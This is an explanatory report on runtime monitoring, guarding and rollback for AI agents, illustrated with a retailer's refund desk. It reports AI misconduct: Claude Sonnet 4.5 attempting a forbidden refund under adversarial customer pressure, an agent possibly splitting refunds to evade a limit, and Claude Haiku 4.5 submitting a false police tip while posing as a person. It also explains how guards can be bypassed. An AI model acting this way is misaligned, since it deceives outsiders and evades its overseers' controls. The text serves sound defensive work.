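A guarantee can also rest on much weaker assumptions. Suppose two programs check outgoing messages for personal data, one missing 1% of cases and the other 2%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case only 0.02% of the time, but if they tend to miss the same messages, the figure could be as high as 1%. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper limits on policy violations that hold however the errors are correlated. The remaining assumptions are the two error rates, which the retailer can test on labelled messages.

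Bloomfield and Rushby prefer runtime guards and call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. Guards are probably the better choice for refunds, because software can require an approval without modelling the agent. Probabilistic models are more useful for the staff and queues around the agent, although Kurečka and colleagues did not test their monitors on an organisation's records.

### What silence from the monitor shows

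When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a simulated controller by 5%, the proof's condition failed at every step, but each of their three monitors raised an alarm in fewer than half of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, all three monitors raised an alarm in every run. At the retailer, a fall in the same-day rate to 60% would break the three-day promise, but even with the best bet, the monitor would need about 560 cases to detect it. At ten escalated cases per working day, that would take about 11 weeks.

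The monitor may also raise no alarm because it lost its money on bets during a long good period. As with R3, it needs to restart its bets or keep some money in reserve.

An interval gives the retailer more information than the absence of an alarm. If staff resolved 300 of 400 cases on the same day, an ordinary 95% interval for a single check runs from about 71% to 79%. This is evidence that the average rate is within that range, whereas a betting monitor could raise no alarm after 400 cases or after only four. Henzinger and colleagues designed their monitor to return such an interval for the model's prediction score. The monitor can also give more weight to the parts of the model that matter for a guarantee. In their lending example, the fairness result depended only on the approval probabilities for each group. The model had the wrong mix of applicants but the right approval probabilities,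 and the weighted monitor found no mismatch in those probabilities.

Such an interval describes only the model's accuracy to date. If the planners used the same range for the weeks before Christmas, when temporary staff handle many of the cases, the retailer can't test how the model performs in those weeks until they arrive.

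## Blocking actions, switching to a fallback and rolling back

The monitors described so far return verdicts, and a verdict prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it in time. Engineers of aircraft and other dangerous machines often use the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the machine. A monitor checks whether the system is approaching danger, and if it is, a simple, verified controller takes over. Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) presents it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

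### Taking over in time

An alarm at the moment of the violation comes too late for the simple controller to help. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish states that satisfy the rule now from states in which the backup can keep it satisfied. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall, but no controller can save it. If the brakes reduce the speed $v$ at a rate $a$, the car can stop within a distance $d$ only if

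$$v^2 \le 2ad.$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to braking at 27 metres.

This calculation depends on the brakes, the position and the speed but not on the main controller, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. When no formula describes the safe states, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. The original architecture still needs a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance, which can be hard to build. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes that requirement and relies on runtime checks instead.

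The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the system took over around the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

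Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by the manufacturer, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This is a strong record, but none of these figures shows how often the system pulls up unnecessarily in service. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026.

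Auto GCAS is also a worked example in F3269, the aviation industry's standard for such designs. The standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), divides the protection into a component that manages the inputs, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These parts must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires, but the function they guard need not. The guarded function can even be a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, like a language model that a retailer rents. The standard also allows a human to act as the recovery function.

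### What can take over at a refund desk

The retailer has a simple and trustworthy fallback for a single payment, which is to hold it. A held refund cannot violate R1, and staff can release it later. The whole desk can't stop like this, so it needs another fallback.

Staff can take over from the agent only while they have the capacity. Suppose 100 requests arrive every hour and staff alone can close 40. The queue then grows by 60 an hour. Starting from 80 open cases, it passes 200 after two hours, and the desk breaks R2 half an hour later. If the queue already stands at 190, the desk breaks R2 after only 40 minutes. The length of the queue determines how late the retailer can switch, just as the distance from the wall does for the car. Safety filters for vehicles usually ignore delayed consequences of this kind. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes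 checking whether a command both avoids a collision and leaves the car able to finish its route with its remaining budget.

An older model can handle the full volume. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of Purdue University slides on Sha's paper, describes a precedent in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated primary flight controller and an older secondary one based on the 747's. However, an older model helps only if it doesn't share the fault. If the agent fails because the return period has changed, the previous version will probably fail too.

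Fixed rules are most like Sha's simple controller. For example, a short program could pay any refund under $50 once the warehouse has scanned the returned item, and send all other requests to staff. An engineer can test such a program thoroughly. If it covers 65% of requests, staff receive 35 an hour instead of 100, a number they can handle. The fallback can also apply to individual cases. Jönsson and colleagues argue that where an application depends on people handling the difficult cases, its model must give reliable uncertainty estimates or abstain when the data shift.

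### Four conditions for preventing an action

Blocking an agent's payment requires control over the payment as well as knowledge of it. Ferrando, whose AgenticRV framework turns activity in different systems into events for monitors, proves that no unsafe action takes effect if four conditions hold:

1. Every action passes through a checkpoint that can hold it.
2. The system checks and carries out actions one at a time, so each check uses the true record of completed actions.
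3. A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe action while the checkpoint is still holding it.
4. A rejection or a monitor failure always blocks the action, and the software carries out the block correctly.

The record is safe at the start because no action has taken effect. A blocked action leaves it unchanged, and the checkpoint releases an action only if the record would remain safe with that action included. The record therefore stays safe after every step.

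Each condition can fail in an ordinary way. The first fails if a developer gives the agent a second route to the payment system. The second fails if the retailer allows only one refund per approval and the agent requests two at the same moment, because both checks find the approval unused and both payments go out. The third fails if the monitor reads a log after the agent has acted, however accurate its verdicts are.

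Ferrando also distinguishes attempted actions from completed ones. Final verdicts are permanent, so if the rule is that the agent never requests an unapproved refund, one such request leaves the monitor at "violated" even though the checkpoint blocked the payment. If the checkpoint blocks on that verdict, it will then refuse every refund, including approved ones. That may be right if the retailer wants to abort the task after any violation, but it would stop a refund desk from working.

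Resetting the monitor after each block is dangerous because it erases the record of earlier approvals and any withdrawal of them. Ferrando instead checks whether the current request is allowed given the actions already completed, and keeps blocked attempts in a separate audit record. In his tests, the system blocked a report containing a secret and later released a harmless one without losing the approval history. A guarded tool call took about 1.2 milliseconds with eight monitors that returned their verdicts immediately, compared with 0.3 milliseconds without monitors.

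### Agent-C

A blocked agent still has a customer to serve. Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, therefore makes the model propose another action. It works as follows:

1. A developer writes the rules in a small formal language, and the system translates them into first-order logic.
2. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules need, such as how the customer originally paid.
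3. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together.
4. If some continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards it and the model generates another.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message in place of a call.

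If $\tau$ is the trace so far, $c$ the proposed call and $\Psi$ the rules, the test in steps 3 and 4 is whether

$$[\![\tau \cdot c]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!]$$

is satisfiable. Only a positive answer releases the call, so a call also fails if the solver runs out of time.

If a model's weights are available, Agent-C can return to the point just before the tool's name and generate from there. Commercial providers don't give enough access for this, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. When Kamath and colleagues tried both methods on a small model, resending the prompt lowered task success in the simulated shop from 42.1% to 36.5% and made the model generate two-thirds more text. Both methods enforced the rules fully.

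The tests of Agent-C covered 165 ordinary customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and 34 tasks in which the customer tried to get the agent to break a rule. In one of these, the customer demands a refund to his PayPal account although he paid by card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions included the policy forbidding it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

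| Agent | Followed the rules, all tasks | Task success, shop | Task success, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 77.4% | 76.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 83.7% | 71.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 42.8% |

The abstract reports that overall task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Weighting the separate results by the number of ordinary tasks gives lower totals, with a rise from about 66% to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from about 61% to 64% for GPT-5. Either way, the gain is between three and five percentage points.

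Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other safeguards, but only on open-weight Qwen3 models. AgentSpec lets developers write rules consisting of a trigger, a condition and a response. DynaGuard is a language model that reads the policy in English and judges each call. The results for the largest Qwen3 model on ordinary shop tasks were:

| Safeguard | Followed the rules | Task success |
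|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

DynaGuard made the agent more compliant but much less useful. With the same model, the agent completed 38.7% of the airline tasks with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C. Ordinary tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C than with no safeguard.

Newer models have superseded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so the gains in task success may be different for current models, but the proof that Agent-C enforces its rules doesn't depend on the model. The proof implies 100% compliance, so a lower figure would have indicated a bug or an unmet assumption. The experiment also found no harm with Agent-C, which is true by definition because harm counts only when the agent breaks the policy. Task success requires compliance too, so part of the improvement may come from tasks that the unguarded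 agent completed by breaking a rule.

The figure means the agent followed the rules as written. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". That formula alone would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card, and Agent-C would count it as compliant. Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the shop's records while it checks a call, which is close to Ferrando's second condition, but staff and warehouse software at a real retailer change those records all day.

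### Limiting the harm before a statistical alarm

A checkpoint cannot enforce a limit such as R3 on a rate. By the time the monitor raises an alarm, customers have received wrong decisions. If an update raises the agent's error rate from 3% to 10%, the fastest of the restarted betting monitors needs about 450 labels, or four and a half days of checking. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day will make about 315 extra wrong ones in that time. The retailer can reduce this number by limiting how many customers a new version affects until there is evidence about it.

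*Shadow deployment* means running the new version on real requests while the current version makes the decisions. It also makes comparison cheap. Suppose both versions decide the same 1,000 requests and disagree on 50. Each decision is either an approval or a refusal, so exactly one version is wrong in each disagreement, and staff need to examine only those 50 cases. If the new version is wrong in 35 and the current one in 15, the new version's error rate is

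$$\frac{35 - 15}{1{,}000} = 2 \text{ percentage points}$$

higher, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. Reaching the same precision with separate random samples would take about 1,500 labels for each version.

Shadow deployment works less well for whole conversations. The customer replies to the current agent, so once the two agents' replies differ, nobody knows how the conversation would have continued with the new one. The retailer also has to block every payment that the shadow version requests, or it will pay some refunds twice.

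In a *staged release*, the new version serves a small share of customers first. Suppose its true error rate is 10%, and a new betting monitor tests it against the 5% limit, which takes about 145 labels:

| Release | Labels per day | Time to alarm | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 daily requests | 100 | 1.5 days | 145 |
| 5% of requests, all checked | 50 | 3 days | 15 |

The alarm takes twice as long to go off, but the harm is a tenth as large. The retailer should choose the customers at random, because a trial on easy cases will make the new version look better than it is. A small release can also miss rare faults. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake in one of every 1,000 decisions, there is about a 50% chance that none will occur in two weeks at 50 decisions a day.

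### Rolling back and retraining

If the alarm follows an update, the quickest remedy is usually a *rollback* to the previous version. The retailer has to keep that version ready to run, along with the instructions, documents and data formats it relies on. A rollback won't help if the retailer's products or policies have changed but the model hasn't. It also doesn't reverse any payments, so staff have to use the log to find and re-examine the faulty version's decisions.

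The retailer then has to decide when the new version may return. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the state is safe again, from latched ones, which wait for a specified release condition. A latched switch is better for a model because, once the new version stops making decisions, the live error rate measures only the old version. An improvement in that rate is therefore no evidence that the new version has recovered. The retailer can collect such evidence by running the repaired version in shadow.

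*Retraining* is the remedy when the world has changed, but it is slower because it needs labelled cases from the new conditions and the new model needs its own acceptance test. Jönsson and colleagues cite a scale on which the most mature organisations retrain their models automatically and continuously. Automatic retraining is risky for refunds, because if the training data include the agent's own uncorrected decisions, the next version will learn the agent's mistakes. A retailer that rents its model usually can't retrain it fully, but it can correct the instructions or documents that the agent reads and test the result as it would any new version.

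### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor can crash or take too long. A checkpoint that *fails open* lets the action through without a verdict, and one that *fails closed* blocks it. Suppose 1% of refunds lack approval, the retailer loses the full amount $A$ of each unapproved one, and it costs $4 of staff time to hold and check a legitimate refund. During an outage, failing closed is cheaper on average if

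$$0.01 \times A > 0.99 \times \$4,$$

which means for refunds above about $400.

This calculation assumes that outages are random. A fraudster who can overload the monitor will send his requests while it is down, so far more than 1% of refunds may be fraudulent during an outage. R1 also has no exception for small amounts, and failing open violates Ferrando's fourth condition, so a retailer that treats R1 as a strict rule has to fail closed. It can limit the cost by blocking only payments while the agent continues to answer questions. For R3 and R4, a monitor outage is no reason to stop the desk, because an hour without new estimates changes little.

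### Automatic response or human decision

The F-16's pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was seconds from hitting the ground, so only an automatic response was possible. Pilots can still override Auto GCAS. Unapproved refunds should also be blocked automatically, because the check takes milliseconds and staff can easily reverse a mistaken block.

An alarm about the error rate leaves more time to respond. If the rate has risen from 3% to 10%, waiting an hour for a manager leads to about three additional wrong decisions at 1,000 decisions a day. Switching the agent off because of a false alarm would send all its requests to staff who can handle fewer than half of them. A person should therefore decide whether to switch it off, as Jönsson and colleagues generally recommend. But if the alarm comes on a Friday evening and nobody reads it for 60 hours, the delay results in about 175 additional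 wrong decisions. For such periods, the retailer can have the monitor automatically restrict the agent to refunds under $50 until someone has looked at the evidence.

An automatic limit can change how the main system behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car that has to reject the best manoeuvre because it would set off the emergency brakes. An agent under pressure to complete its tasks might split an $80 refund into two payments of $40 to stay under a refund limit, so the limit should apply to the total for each order.

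## Running many monitors in one organisation

Suppose the retailer runs 100 models, each with four betting monitors, and each monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If all 400 requirements hold, the retailer should expect up to 20 false alarms on average over the monitors' lifetime. This count leaves out temporal-logic monitors like the one for R1. Their verdicts don't depend on chance, so their false alarms come from faulty logs or classifiers, and a stricter statistical threshold can't prevent them.

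The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% equally among the 400 monitors. Each monitor's alarm threshold rises from 20 to 400/0.05 = 8,000. The chance of any false alarm in the whole company is then at most 5%, however the monitors depend on one another. The price is a longer delay. If an agent's error rate has jumped to 10%, the bet that needed about 145 labels now needs

$$\frac{\ln 8{,}000}{0.0206} \approx 436.$$

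The threshold is 400 times as high, but the delay only triples, because the gambler's wealth grows exponentially.

Restarted monitors need a correction even more. If each monitor raises a false alarm every 100 days, the worst case for a threshold of 10,000, a company with 400 of them gets four false alarms a day. If each alarm takes an afternoon to investigate, that is full-time work for two people. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that multiplying the threshold by the number of monitors also works for restarted monitors. With a threshold of 4 million, the company waits on average at least 10,000 rounds of labels for its first false alarm, where a round is one new label for every monitor.

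The table gives the approximate number of labels until an alarm when the limit on false alarms applies to the whole company:

| Monitor | One monitor | 400 monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Single bet, started when the fault begins | 145 | 436 |
| Restarts with shrinking starting amounts, fault after 10,000 cases | 1,040 | 1,330 |
| Restarts with $1 each | 450 | 740 |

In every row, 400 monitors need about 290 more labels than one. Doubling their number again would add only about 34.

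Labelling is the larger expense. Checking 100 decisions a day for each of 100 models means 10,000 labels a day. At three minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, or more than 60 full-time staff. If the retailer can obtain only 1,000 labels a day, each model gets ten, and collecting 436 labels takes over six weeks. It therefore makes sense to give more labels to the models that can do the most harm. The retailer can also divide the 5% unequally. If the ten most important monitors share half of it, each has a threshold of 400, which takes about 290 labels to reach. The threshold for each of the other 390 rises to 15,600, which takes about 470.

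### Controlling the share of false alarms

The retailer may accept a few false alarms if most alarms are real. Statisticians call the expected share of false ones among all alarms the *false discovery rate*. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a rule that limits it. The monitor program sorts the gamblers' wealth from largest to smallest and finds the largest number $r$ for which

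$$W_{(r)} \ge \frac{8{,}000}{r},$$

where $W_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th largest wealth. It then raises an alarm for the top $r$ monitors. Suppose five gamblers have $2,100, $1,900, $1,800, $1,700 and $1,650, and the other 395 have less than $20. Nobody has reached $8,000, but the fifth-largest amount is above 8,000/5 = 1,600, so all five monitors raise an alarm.

The rule is useful when one cause affects many models. If a supplier's update raises the error rate of 20 agents to 10%, the threshold falls to 400 once all 20 have reached it, and the alarm takes about 290 labels instead of 436. The 5% limit holds however the monitors depend on one another. The older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses ordinary significance tests, does not guarantee this in general.

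Checking the fleet every day requires another condition. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the data in one stream can reveal another stream's future. Suppose two monitors use the same refund decisions, but the labels reach the second monitor a day later. Anyone who sees the first monitor's labels knows how the second gambler's next bets will turn out, and can choose to read her wealth just before she loses. Her bets are then no longer fair to that reader. The problem doesn't arise if the streams are independent, or if past outcomes don't help predict a new case's outcome once its recorded circumstances are known. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas expect the latter to hold in most reasonable applications. In the example, the retailer can avoid the problem by releasing both sets of labels together.

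If monitors are certain to raise a false alarm eventually, no rule can keep the share of false alarms low at every moment. When nothing has changed, the first alarm is false, so staff who check at that point see a share of 100%, however long they waited. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore let the permitted share grow with the expected length of monitoring. To keep it below 5% at any time within 10,000 rounds, their rule uses a threshold of 80 million instead of 8,000, and a single faulty model then takes about 880 labels to detect. In simulations with 100 data streams, the rule found more of the real changes, and sooner, than an older method adjusted for the same period. The guarantee covers only the monitors above the threshold at the time of the report. A ticket system that keeps last month's alarms open produces a different list, which may contain a larger share of false alarms.

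### Who owns an alarm

Someone has to find the cause of each alarm, and the right person to handle it depends on that cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, gives the example of a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. A monitor raises an alarm because visits by younger users have dropped. A marketing campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case nobody needs to act. A competitor's sale may have changed young people's behaviour, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a faulty data feed may be losing records of visits, in which case an engineer has to repair it. Telling these cases apart requires information from the marketing calendar, the market news and the error logs.

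Leest and colleagues report that engineers in companies usually set monitoring thresholds by individual judgement and often record their reasons only in chat messages or private notes. For example, an engineer might set an alert for when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. When that engineer leaves, the next one can't tell whether ten percent was a considered choice. Badly chosen thresholds also cause alert fatigue, where staff stop taking alarms seriously because so many were unimportant.

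A *runbook*, the written instructions for an alarm, can settle the ownership in advance. For the retailer it might contain the following:

| Alarm | Owner | First step |
|---|---|---|
| R1, missing approval | Refund manager | Check the held payment against the approval system |
| R2, long queue | Shift manager | Move staff to the queue |
| R3, wrong decisions | Product manager for the agent | Compare errors before and after the last update |
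| R4, gap between groups | Product manager, with legal | Compare similar requests from both groups |
| R5, same-day resolution | Staff planner | Check which type of case has changed |

Job titles are a poor guide to who can do this work. Jönsson and colleagues found that their consortium's members used "data scientist" for anyone from an analyst who builds dashboards to a specialist in uncertainty and system behaviour. They warn that organisations often fail with AI because staff lack the skills their titles suggest. This mismatch is likely with a betting monitor, whose owner has to know that a wealth of $15 is not an alarm and that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove compliance.

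### Maturity levels and premature automation

*AI Application Operations* includes a scale for how far an organisation's monitoring has developed:

| Level | Monitoring |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Occasional checks and manual dashboards for speed and availability |
| 2 | Central metrics, drift detection, logs of inputs and predictions |
| 3 | Automatic alerts, checks for unfamiliar inputs, triggers for retraining |
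| 4 | Business, fairness and compliance measures in one view, and formal runtime verification |
| 5 | Prediction of lost value before it occurs |

Jönsson and colleagues advise organisations to move up a level only when they have a demonstrated need and the necessary competence. This is sensible for methods like ProbSTL, but the scale puts all formal verification too late. Checking R1 requires a short formula and a log that contains approvals, whereas the retraining triggers at level 3 require reliable labels and a trustworthy test of each new model. A retailer at level 1 could check R1 long before it should let software retrain models. An organisation whose agent is already refusing customers should also not wait until level 4 to measure R4.

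*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) is more convincing when it warns against premature automation. If software retrains a model or returns to an earlier version without a named owner or documented criteria, nobody can later trace who was responsible for the change or why it happened. Suppose a drift alarm starts a retraining run, and the new model refuses too many refunds. The engineer who set the trigger may have left, and the manager responsible for refunds may not know that the model changed. The paper proposes a gradual approach in which software first recommends a response, then carries it out after a person approves, and acts alone only once its choices have proved correct. A rule that automatically blocks unapproved refunds can skip these stages.

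### What reviews find about practice

Most published work on monitoring concerns the model's technical behaviour. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources and found that performance and drift received much more attention, and had more mature tools, than fairness and other aspects of responsible use.

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources on systems in live use, 57 of them from outside academic publishing. The reviewers divide a system into five layers, from data preparation to the business application. Most sources describe monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, but only eight cover four layers and none covers all five. Only two describe monitoring changes in the relation between inputs and correct outcomes, such as those caused by a shorter return period. Metrics for speed, errors and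 drift appear in more sources than metrics for effects on users or the business.

The review lists nine techniques for detecting problems, including comparisons of distributions, fixed thresholds, simple rules and language models that grade outputs. It has no separate category for temporal logic or anytime-valid testing. The closest categories are rule-based checks, which mostly test data quality, and ordinary significance tests.

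Evidence that these monitors work is also scarce. Of 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and 9 report an evaluation in live use. Evidence is scarcest for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources are websites for monitoring tools. The review therefore partly records what vendors offer, which may differ from what their customers use.

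Its findings on staff are better supported because they draw on interviews with 126 practitioners and surveys of 720, as well as the other sources. The most common difficulties are finding the cause of a problem across connected components (31 sources) and gaps in skills and ownership (30 sources). Software usually detects problems and sends alerts automatically, while people choose the thresholds and investigate the causes. Adding detectors alone would increase this human work, which is already the bottleneck.

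### A false tip and an 81-day delay

A 2026 case shows how long an unwanted action can go unreported, even at a leading AI company. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model posed as a person who might have information about the case, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

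The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They had marked the tip as spam, which limited the harm but probably also removed the best chance that someone outside Anthropic would notice. On October 9, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Anthropic described unintended actions on other real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and called their impact minimal. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

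A monitor of average behaviour would almost certainly have missed a single false tip. A rule in the style of R1 could have caught it at once:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall s\,\big(\text{submit}(s) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approval}(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is a form on an outside website. A checkpoint could hold each submission until a person approved it. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and a task that tells a model to try things out on random pages almost invites it to fill in forms.

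Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time monitor. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment or aggressively probe it, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also ran automated checks over records of recent internal evaluations. These measures address both prevention and slow detection. However, the description doesn't make clear whether the classifier would have stopped the Philadelphia tip, since the task required the model to use websites.

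The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to inform the police. Better monitoring can shorten only the first. For the second, a runbook should state who contacts people outside the company and how soon. The retailer's runbook should likewise state who tells a customer that the agent wrongly refused their refund, and how soon, because the customer may never find out otherwise.

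### What laws and standards require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must have a documented plan, collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and use the data to check whether the system still complies with the Act. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a model that assesses people's creditworthiness does. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

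ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. It is voluntary unless a contract requires it. An organisation that adopts it has to decide what to measure, how and when to measure it, and when to evaluate the results. Jönsson and colleagues read the standard as requiring continuous improvement and use it, together with Article 72, as the basis for tracking versions, access and audit records.

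In the United States, NIST's report on monitoring deployed AI systems describes difficulties and open questions but imposes no duties. Bank supervisors went further in their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, telling banks to keep an inventory of their models, monitor them continually and compare their predictions with actual outcomes.

None of these texts prescribes temporal logic or anytime-valid tests. They leave the method to the organisation, which is reasonable given how few methods have evidence from live use, but ISO/IEC 42001 does call for methods that give valid results. Staff who repeat an ordinary significance test every evening don't meet that requirement, but they could meet it with an anytime-valid test. A log checked against R1 is also much better evidence of compliance than a policy document. Still, the lack of detail leaves organisations unsure what is enough. In the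 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, nine sources identify the lack of accepted monitoring standards as a problem, and only two offer any remedy.

Some teams turn legal and safety requirements into rules that software can check, which is called compliance-as-code. The software can then block an update that lacks the required test results. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviewed 44 studies and found that such systems rarely connect alarms raised in live use with the responsible person and the compliance record. Its two reviewers initially agreed only weakly on which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. However, the finding fits the practitioners' complaints about unclear ownership.

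### Monitoring results in an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The retailer's case might be that no refund is paid without approval, supported by the design of the payment checkpoint, tests of the monitor and records from live use. Monitoring can strengthen such a case with evidence from real conditions, which tests before launch can't provide.

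How much we can conclude from an absence of alarms depends on what the monitor could have detected. A year without an R1 alarm is strong evidence if every payment passes through the log. If staff then discover a second payment route that bypasses the log, the record no longer supports the claim about all refunds. Auditors can check independently by comparing 3,000 randomly chosen payments with the supervisors' logins. If they find that every one was approved, the share of unapproved refunds is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

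An alarm can undermine one claim and support another. If the R3 monitor detects a faulty update after five days and the retailer returns to the old version, the claim that the error rate always stays below 5% has failed, but the claim that the retailer finds and corrects such faults within a week has gained some support. The Philadelphia tip, by contrast, apparently did little harm but would have disproved any claim that Anthropic finds and reports such actions within days.

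Safety engineers traditionally write assurance cases by hand, so a case can be out of date as soon as a team changes the model. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a "living" case that software updates. Each piece of evidence becomes a record containing the property, a description, the metric, its value, the supporting logs and the conditions under which the value holds. A cryptographic hash ties the record to one exact version of a model or data set. The software uses rules to combine the components' records into claims about the whole system, and it blocks a release that doesn't meet the organisation's policy. A prototype did this for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents.

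The rules for combining evidence need as much scrutiny as the evidence. In one of Zhao's examples, two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and a rule described as conservative gives the combined system the lower score. If the system works only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, its true score could be as low as 0.4. Adding the two failure rates, 0.2 and 0.4, gives an upper limit on the system's failure rate that holds however the failures are related.

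The fingerprint is useful for R3, which needs a new baseline for every version of the agent. When the version changes, the old record no longer matches, and the software can require a new test. But a retailer that rents its model can't compute a fingerprint of the supplier's weights. It can record only the version name that the supplier reports, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice of every change it makes without changing that name.
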